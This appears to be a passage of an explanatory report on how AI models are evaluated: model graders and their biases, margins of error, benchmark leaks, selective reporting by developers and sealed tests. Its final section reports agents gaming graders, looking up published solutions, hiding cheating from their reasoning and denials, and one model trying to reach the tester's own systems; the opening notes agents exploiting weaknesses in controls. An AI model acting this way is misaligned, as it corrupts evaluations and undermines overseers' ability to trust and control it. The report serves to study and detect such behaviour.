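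A strict list of approved sites would probably have prevented most of what happened in the British test, including the messages between agents. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where network access was already limited. In such cases, the more relevant advice is to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

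NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, and agreed criteria for the severity of an incident. They list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two organisations may classify the same incident differently. NIST plans to update its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents and is exploring new resources for model developers, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

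## Scoring answers and stating uncertainty

After a run, testers grade the answers, combine the grades into a score and estimate how far off that score could be. Graders make mistakes, and another run or set of items would have given a somewhat different score.

### Three kinds of grader

The cheapest way to grade answers is with a program, which can compare a reply with an answer key, run code against tests, or check that an agent has found the right flag. The program gives the same answer the same mark every time, but it can fail a correct answer that comes in an unexpected format, as happened in the Network's first joint exercise.

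A program can't judge an explanation of a laboratory procedure. AISI asks open-ended questions, which typically produce answers of 100 to 400 words, partly because a model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the wrong options.

A human expert or a language model has to score such answers, usually with a rubric. Some rubrics describe what an answer must contain to earn each score, while others list criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations, and an answer loses marks for meeting some of them.

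Expert graders set the standard for quality, but they are expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using a language model as a grader on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. The simplest method, a single prompt with one rubric, worked best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria or optimising the prompt automatically did worse. In several cases the single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert people, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But RAND, which published the study, describes the human comparison as a small, preliminary pilot, and an institute worried about biological weapons would want experts to do the grading.

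### What model graders get wrong

Model graders often favour longer answers, certain writing styles and their own answers, according to research that Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) review in *Skewed Score*. Some also make circular choices, picking answer A over B, B over C and C over A, so no ranking fits them all.

Self-preference is a particular problem when testers compare models from different developers, and clear criteria don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models grade answers against criteria that a program could also check. On coding problems, most of the models wrongly passed their own failed answers more often than those of unrelated models, about 20 times as often in GPT-5's case. But 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, so that ratio reflects a small number of mistakes.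 On an instruction-following benchmark, the bias was much weaker and was statistically significant for only two models.

On HealthBench, which has more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, which could easily reorder the leading models. The estimate is rough because Pombal and colleagues had no doctors' verdicts for comparison and used the majority vote of five models instead. A few models graded their own answers more harshly than those of other models.

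Hiding the names of the models does little to stop judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. The judges also favoured other models from their own family about as much as they favoured themselves.

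A panel of judges from several developers helps more. Pombal and colleagues found that majority voting reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that it worked mainly because the panel included accurate judges. However, averaging scores can't make up for a vague question. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers rated the same texts on several qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from the choice of model and from how each model rated particular texts. For sentiment, a relatively clear quality, the texts accounted for 74%. These texts weren't answers from AI models, but a panel asked to rate "helpfulness" could have the same problem.

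### Checking a model grader against people

The Network's guide recommends that testers compare a model grader's marks with human marks on a sample of answers. Overall agreement isn't enough, because the grader can make two kinds of mistake that push the score in opposite directions.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model's true accuracy is 40%, the grader will pass 0.9 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 54% of its answers. If the true accuracy is 90%, the grader will pass 84%. A real gap of 50 points between two such models therefore looks like 30, because the grader overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger one's.

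Testers who know both error rates can reverse the effect:

true accuracy = (observed score − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected)

For the weak model, this gives (0.54 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.40, the correct figure.

The error rates come from the human-marked sample, so they are uncertain too. Suppose experts mark 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones to estimate them. Even if the grader then marks an unlimited number of answers, the corrected score of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 9.8 points. (If testers repeated the exercise many times, the range within that margin would contain the true value about 95% of the time.) If the experts had instead marked 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the grader, the margin would have been 6.8 points. With a grader that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer,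 the corrected score's margin would be 3.4 points. A model grader therefore has to be quite accurate before it gives a more precise score than the human marks alone.

The correction can widen a false gap between two models. Suppose both models have a true accuracy of 60%, and the grader accepts 90% of each model's right answers. It also accepts 30% of one model's wrong answers but 45% of the other's, because the second model belongs to the grader's own family. The observed scores are 66% and 72%. If testers correct both with the 30% figure, the scores become 60% and 70%, and the gap grows from 6 points to 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers not to share one set of error rates between models without a good reason, and to be especially careful when the models are nearly tied.

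Testers also need to know whether a grader disagrees with people at random or in a consistent direction. A grader that gives every answer two points less than an expert would never agree with the expert, but it would rank the answers in the same order. Dubois and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, separate the two kinds of disagreement with a regression. It predicts each score from who graded the answer, which AI model wrote it and how long it is, so a tester can see whether the grader is strict, favours one model or rewards length. They demonstrate the method on simulated data, which shows that it can detect these biases but not how large they are in practice.

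### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

With the answers graded, testers have to decide how to combine repeated trials of the same item. If p is the chance of success on one trial, k is the number of trials and the trials are independent, the three common measures are:

| Measure | Formula | p = 10%, ten trials | p = 90%, ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-trial accuracy | p, estimated as successes ÷ trials | 10% | 90% |
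| At least one success (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 65% | Almost 100% |
| Success on every trial (pass^k) | p^k | Almost 0% | 35% |

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is suitable for measuring dangerous capabilities because an attacker can keep trying. For a product that works unsupervised, a suitable measure is whether the model succeeds on every trial. Per-trial accuracy is usually enough when a person always checks the work.

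A product can also do harm, and even one instance is a concern. An agent that does something destructive in 1% of jobs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 jobs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

The formulas apply to one item at a time, so testers can't simply put a benchmark average into them. For example, two models could both score 90% but differ in reliability. If one has a 90% chance of solving each item, it has only a 35% chance of solving a given item on all ten of ten attempts. If the other always solves the same 90% of items and always fails the rest, retrying doesn't help an attacker. Princeton University researchers point out that people can plan around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not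 around failures that change from run to run.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this with (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks. A task that the model always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. The first model in the example would score 0.64 and the second would score 1. When they ran 15 models five times on each task, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

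### Accuracy on these items or on items like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report (AI 800-3), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to those. The estimate may be the same for both, such as 70%, but the uncertainty differs.

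Scores vary for two reasons. A model may get the same item right on one trial and wrong on the next (variance within items), and it is more likely to get some items right than others (variance between items). Only variance within items affects benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed. Both kinds affect generalized accuracy, since a different selection of items could have been harder or easier.

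benchmark margin = 1.96 × √(variance within items ÷ (items × trials))

generalized margin = 1.96 × √((variance between items + variance within items ÷ trials) ÷ items)

Here "trials" means trials per item, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% margin. Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 items, with a variance of 0.14 between items and 0.07 within them.

| Items | Trials per item | Total answers | Benchmark margin (points) | Generalized margin (points) |
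|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Running five trials per item more than halves the benchmark margin but hardly changes the generalized margin. Repeating an item measures the model's performance on that item more precisely, but gives no information about other items the benchmark's creators could have written. Even with unlimited trials per item, the generalized margin stays at 5.2 points. Using the same total of 1,000 answers to cover 1,000 different items reduces it to 2.8 points.

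Repeated trials are still useful, because a tester with only one trial per item can't separate the two variances. The usual shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. With one trial per item, that gives the 6.4-point margin, which is right for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Most claims about a model's ability need this wider margin, but a developer checking whether an update has broken anything on a fixed set of tests needs the narrower one.

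Some testers try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking each question more times cannot reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score.

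The margins above also assume that the items are independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, are 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that fails one in English will probably fail it in French. When Miller allowed for this dependence in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

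Adding test items doesn't remove every kind of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wording as another source of variation, which testers can reduce by averaging over several versions. To reduce the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, they have to try alternatives. For agents, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates general differences between models from how well each model suits a particular scaffold. If testers have used only one scaffold, adding tasks will not show whether the models would rank the same with another.

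### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. Its simplest form gives each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer. That chance is about 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by 1 on the method's scale, and about 27% if difficulty exceeds ability by 1.

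"Generalized" refers to the step that turns this difference into a probability between 0 and 100%. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model the testers chose, but treats item difficulties as random draws from a wider population. It estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the models' answers, so each model's results help to estimate how hard the items are. Item response theory uses much the same idea to put different models on one scale.

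The NIST team applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, but with narrower margins of error in many cases. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

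The estimated difficulty of the questions had little relation to the labels their writers gave them. On GPQA-Diamond, questions labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and expert-level had almost the same median difficulty for the models. People and models may find different things hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a tester shouldn't assume that a model which solves "expert" questions has reached a higher level of ability. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions.

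The method also shows differences that are hidden in an average score. A set of the models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one on judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions. A tester with money for more runs would therefore start by adding new questions to the table task, while repeating the existing questions would help more on the logic task.

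These gains depend on assumptions. The items must be a reasonable sample of the wider population, their difficulties must roughly follow the distribution the tester specified, often a bell curve, and answers to different items must be independent once ability and difficulty are taken into account. The simplest version also assumes that items hard for one model are hard for the others. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data, which NIST considers an advantage because a poor fit may expose a fault in the benchmark.

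The last assumption can fail for simple reasons. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed results on 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard items and found that, on yes-or-no questions, the pattern of successes was closely linked to whether the correct answer was yes or no. Some models may favour one answer, and a single difficulty value per item can't represent that.

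The sampling assumption is harder to test. Benchmark creators rarely draw items at random from a defined population, and Bean and colleagues found that many choose them for convenience. A generalized margin of 5 points therefore applies to other questions of the same kind, but not to the problems people face at work.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Testers can compare models more precisely by looking at the difference on each item instead of comparing two averages. Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 items once each:

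| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 132 | 16 |
| **A wrong** | 4 | 48 |

Model A scores 74% and model B scores 68% on the same 200 items. If the testers treat the scores as independent, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of 8.9 points, so it could easily be chance. But the models are both right or both wrong on 180 items, which give no reason to prefer either. On the other 20, A is right 16 times and B 4 times. The standard error of the paired difference is √(20 − 12² ÷ 200) ÷ 200, where 20 is the number of items on which they disagree and 12 is A's lead. This equals 2.2 points, which gives a margin of error of 4.3 points, so A's lead is statistically significant.

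Pairing takes no extra work, but it helps less when the models succeed on different items. In the BIG-Bench Hard data, a Phi model got 3,253 of the 5,761 items right and a DeepSeek model got 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. The difference in their scores is 0.2 percentage points, and pairing reduces its margin of error only from 1.8 points to 1.6. Although the two models are tied on average, one could still be much better than the other for a particular job.

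Before running a comparison, testers can calculate how many items they need. Miller's formula, for a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is, comes to:

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences ÷ (smallest difference worth detecting)²

With a variance of 1/9, testers need about 969 items to detect a difference as small as 3 points. This applies only if they know each model's exact chance of success on every item. If they have only one right-or-wrong answer per item from each model, and each model has a variance of 1/6 within items, the paired variance rises to 4/9 and they need about 3,900 items. With ten answers per item from each model, they would need about 1,260.

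Many benchmarks are far smaller. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 items. With that many items and the same variances, testers who run one trial per item can reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. Ten trials per item lower this threshold to about 7.5 points, and unlimited trials lower it to 6.6. If the decision depends on a 3-point difference, the testers need a larger benchmark. Studies with human participants need similar calculations, but recruiting another thousand people is much harder than running another thousand items.

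## Checking for leaked test items and selective reporting

A margin of error accounts only for chance. A developer's score can also mislead, even without any intent to deceive, because the model trained on the test items or very similar material, or because the developer published only its best results.

### How items leak and how much it matters

Developers train models on text from much of the web, and people soon copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks into five kinds according to what would prevent them. A private test set prevents only one of the five.

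| What the model has seen | Example | What would prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The test items | The questions and answers are on a website in the training data | Keeping the items private |
| The sources behind the items | A private genetics test draws on published case reports | Writing items that require several sources |
| How events turned out | The model "predicts" a discovery that scientists made before its training data ended | Asking about things still unknown at that date |
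| Many items of the same pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, then comparing scores |
| The answer, during the test | The model finds the answer online or in a file | Isolating the test environment and reading transcripts |

Seeing a test item in training doesn't always help a model much. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on a private fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Versions that had seen a task's fact scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher than versions that hadn't, which scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Rewording the tasks didn't remove the gain. Even these gains came after each fact had appeared in training at least 32 times,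 so finding an item in the training data doesn't show that the model learned the answer.

Training on whole benchmarks can have a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies each of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and no leaked items averaged 42.5%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%.

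### Near copies in the training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training material that poses the same problem as a test item in different words. They chose the model Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched 260 gigabytes, which included all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether learning to solve a passage would be enough to solve the item.

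The search found near copies of 76% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces and of every basic Python task in MBPP. It also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed that error.

Developers usually filter out training text that overlaps with benchmarks, as the Olmo team did. Spiesberger and colleagues tested how many near copies of benchmark items such filters would remove.

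| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's, which looks for 13 matching words in a row | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4's, which looks for 50 matching characters in a row | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

They then measured the effect on scores using MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no near copies in the Olmo data they searched. They split its 250 items in half, wrote four near copies of each item in one half, and mixed these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. On the other half, which had no copies, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data.

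That is a large effect, but the rate of four copies per 10,000 examples came from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common online. A harder or more unusual benchmark may have far fewer copies. Part of Olmo's gain also came from a fall in the clean version's score. Models may also learn some real skill from near copies, since near copies of MBPP problems raised scores on a different coding benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%.

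### Checks that outsiders can make

Only someone with the training data can search them for overlaps, and for closed models that means the developer. Where the data are public, researchers can also compare scores on items with and without close matches. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two coding benchmarks. Leaks may not fully explain these gaps, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near copies, and models might do better on easier problems anyway.

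Benchmark creators can put a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then exclude from training any document that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. A model that completes the string has almost certainly trained on a file containing it, though perhaps not on the answers. But people may copy the questions without the string, so a model that can't complete it may still have trained on them.

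Testers can also check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to an item's exact wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that this signal can be weak in modern models.

Another check is to write a parallel test, a new set of items as similar as possible to the public ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on 500 public items and 84% on 500 new ones. The 6-point drop has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably not due to chance. But the new items may be harder. If an older model, trained before the public items existed, drops by 4 points, leaked items may account for only about 2 points of the newer model's drop, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

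A parallel test can also miss a leak. In the MuSR experiment, near copies raised scores on items the models had never seen, so a contaminated model could do well on new items in the same style. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend adding a control benchmark that tests the same skill in a different way. If a model improves on the main benchmark but not on the control, the gain may be limited to that style of item.

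Testers can compare a model's scores on items published before and after its training data cut-off. LiveCodeBench, for example, records the release date of each programming problem. A sudden drop in scores at the cut-off suggests a leak, while a gradual decline may mean that the problems have become harder. The check depends on knowing the true cut-off date, and a new problem can still follow an old template.

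Finally, testers can compare a model's scores on public and private benchmarks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench allow this comparison. DeepSeek's own scores also differ from CAISI's. This check is limited because two benchmarks rarely measure exactly the same thing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied a similar idea across the industry. It compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they had not. If developers were training for the first group or publishing only good results, their models should look more capable on those nine. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against widespread gaming, though 19 benchmarks may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

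### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The model has to fix the bug, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and developers came to report scores on it in most major launches. OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores.

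OpenAI investigated why the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it left out.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. CAISI later measured 87.1% for Opus 4.8, so the model probably passed some of the flawed tests, either by guessing the missing details or by remembering them.

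OpenAI also found signs of memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. GPT-5 had the answers, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification code.

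This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count of leaked tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much memorisation raised the scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and in a separate review, engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

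The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass. On the others, the model more likely got lucky or had memorized the solution.

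Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI, a research group, labels the older SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page, but CAISI still used that benchmark to evaluate GLM-5.2 in July. It can still distinguish models that are far apart in ability, but a difference of a few points between leading models means very little.

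### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can mislead people with accurate scores by publishing only the favourable ones. Suppose two models are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that publishes only its five best comparisons will show an average lead of about 3.6 points.

Developers can also choose a different model version or setting for each test. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

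An outsider usually checks by running a fixed list of benchmarks under the same conditions for every model. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on some benchmarks. A lower score doesn't prove that the developer cheated, because the outsider may have used a worse prompt or a smaller budget.

Outsiders can't check benchmarks that a company keeps to itself. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal software benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model, without saying what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. OpenAI also warned of evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro but still reported the model's score. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail that shows how people reviewed the items, what they did about leaks, and how models score on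 any cleaner subset.

Few developers or researchers provide that much. Angulo and colleagues had two people code a set of model reports and evaluation papers. Only 13% of the documents stated the budget for drawing out the model's ability, and none addressed all five kinds of leak. These rates are uncertain because the coders often disagreed about which questions applied to which document.

### Chatbot Arena and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

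On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and published only the best score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

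The highest score is partly luck, as it is when testers report the best of many prompts. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

The size of the bias is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about its own simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It added that the margins of error for the identical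 copies overlapped.

The overlap doesn't refute the criticism, because a developer that picks the higher of two scores benefits from chance. In the test with identical copies, the standard error was about 10 points. At that error, the best score among 27 identical versions would be about 20 points too high on average. That could move a model up several places, but is far less than 100 points. More votes per version would reduce the bias, and votes after release would gradually dilute it.

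A developer also gains by finding a version that voters really prefer, which LMArena considers a benefit of testing. This is a fair point if the company releases that version, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its users' questions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

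Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies could test many versions. LMArena says any developer could, under a policy it published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. If each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten identical versions would still score about 15 points too high, and its score would not be marked as provisional.

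### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, an organisation runs models on items that it never publishes. NIST (2026) set out such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 24 July. Data owners supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer models. NIST runs the tests and scores every model the same way.

In the first three tests, models interpret images. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny devices that trap single electrons), another 10,000 on human genetic variants, and the third 3,000 on recognising public safety incidents. NIST will post the results for every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it. This makes AITE a check on selective reporting as well as contamination, because a company can't submit several versions and disclose only the best result.

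The programme is still small. It began with results from a single model, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on other data and tasks. Because participation is voluntary, developers can also skip tests they expect to do badly on.

Semi-private test sets are less secure. The organisers don't publish the items, but they send them to models running on developers' servers, where a developer could record them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's outputs. A second test set that never leaves the organisers' computers could help reveal such a leak, but only for models the organisers can run themselves.

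CAISI is looking for ways to test models when neither the tester nor the developer wants to share confidential information. In March 2026, it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computing across organisations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The work will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov.

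A hospital, for example, could keep patient records on its own computers, run an approved test there and release only the scores. A test is harder to arrange when both the model and the questions are secret, because it has to run somewhere that both owners trust. The agreement covers research into such methods, and CAISI hopes the results will inform voluntary standards.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can check a test for mistakes only if they can see it. MMLU has been public for years, and in December 2026 Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder reported wrong answers in its key. They ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and examined 69 disputed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key was wrong on 63 of the 69, which is only about 1.2% of the 5,406 questions, but such errors matter more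 now that the best models score above 90%.

OpenAI's reviewers likewise needed the tasks, tests and reference solutions to find the faults in the two SWE-bench sets. PortBench may have similar faults or favour one developer's models, but only CAISI and anyone it shares the items with could find out.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers may withhold example questions about chemical and biological weapons for security or to avoid contamination. They could still publish the number of questions, the scores of human experts and how they checked the answer key.

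Testers can also let independent reviewers inspect the full set in confidence. The reviewers should include people who don't depend on the tester for work, and the tester should publish the share of items the reviewers found faulty. If a test has no dangerous content, testers can publish its items when they retire them. Outsiders can then find the remaining errors, though people will already have made decisions based on the scores.

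## Checking for models that cheat, underperform or recognise the test

A sealed test keeps its items out of training data, but a model's behaviour during the test can still distort its score. The model may reach the right result without doing the task, which makes the score too high, or deliberately underperform, which makes it too low. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model which recognises the test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse because it assumes that its actions have no consequences.

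### How agents cheat

An agent that can run code and search the internet has many more ways to cheat than a model that only answers questions. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman of CAISI used an AI tool to search the centre's past transcripts and sorted the cheating they found into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the grader without doing the task, for example by crashing a server it was supposed to break into by exploiting a particular flaw.

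| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures, since the tool may have missed some cases. On the first two benchmarks, the effect is smaller than the usual margin of error, but 4.8 points could reverse the ranking of two similar models. Internet access can have a larger effect. CAISI's *Background* to the findings mentions that models' performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosts many of the benchmarks.

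AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counted both successful and failed attempts to cheat. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in AISI's cyber tests. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, so these rates equal about 67 and 37 runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that training methods matter as well as ability.

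AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results. However, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model being tested kept working on it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

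Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Testers can prevent some cheating by changing the test. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre is moving its coding tests offline and limiting cyber agents to installing software and visiting approved sites. It has also rewritten unclear rules. Its old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up further details, although a human researcher would normally download the target's source code. The new instructions allow this but state that crashing the server counts as a failure.

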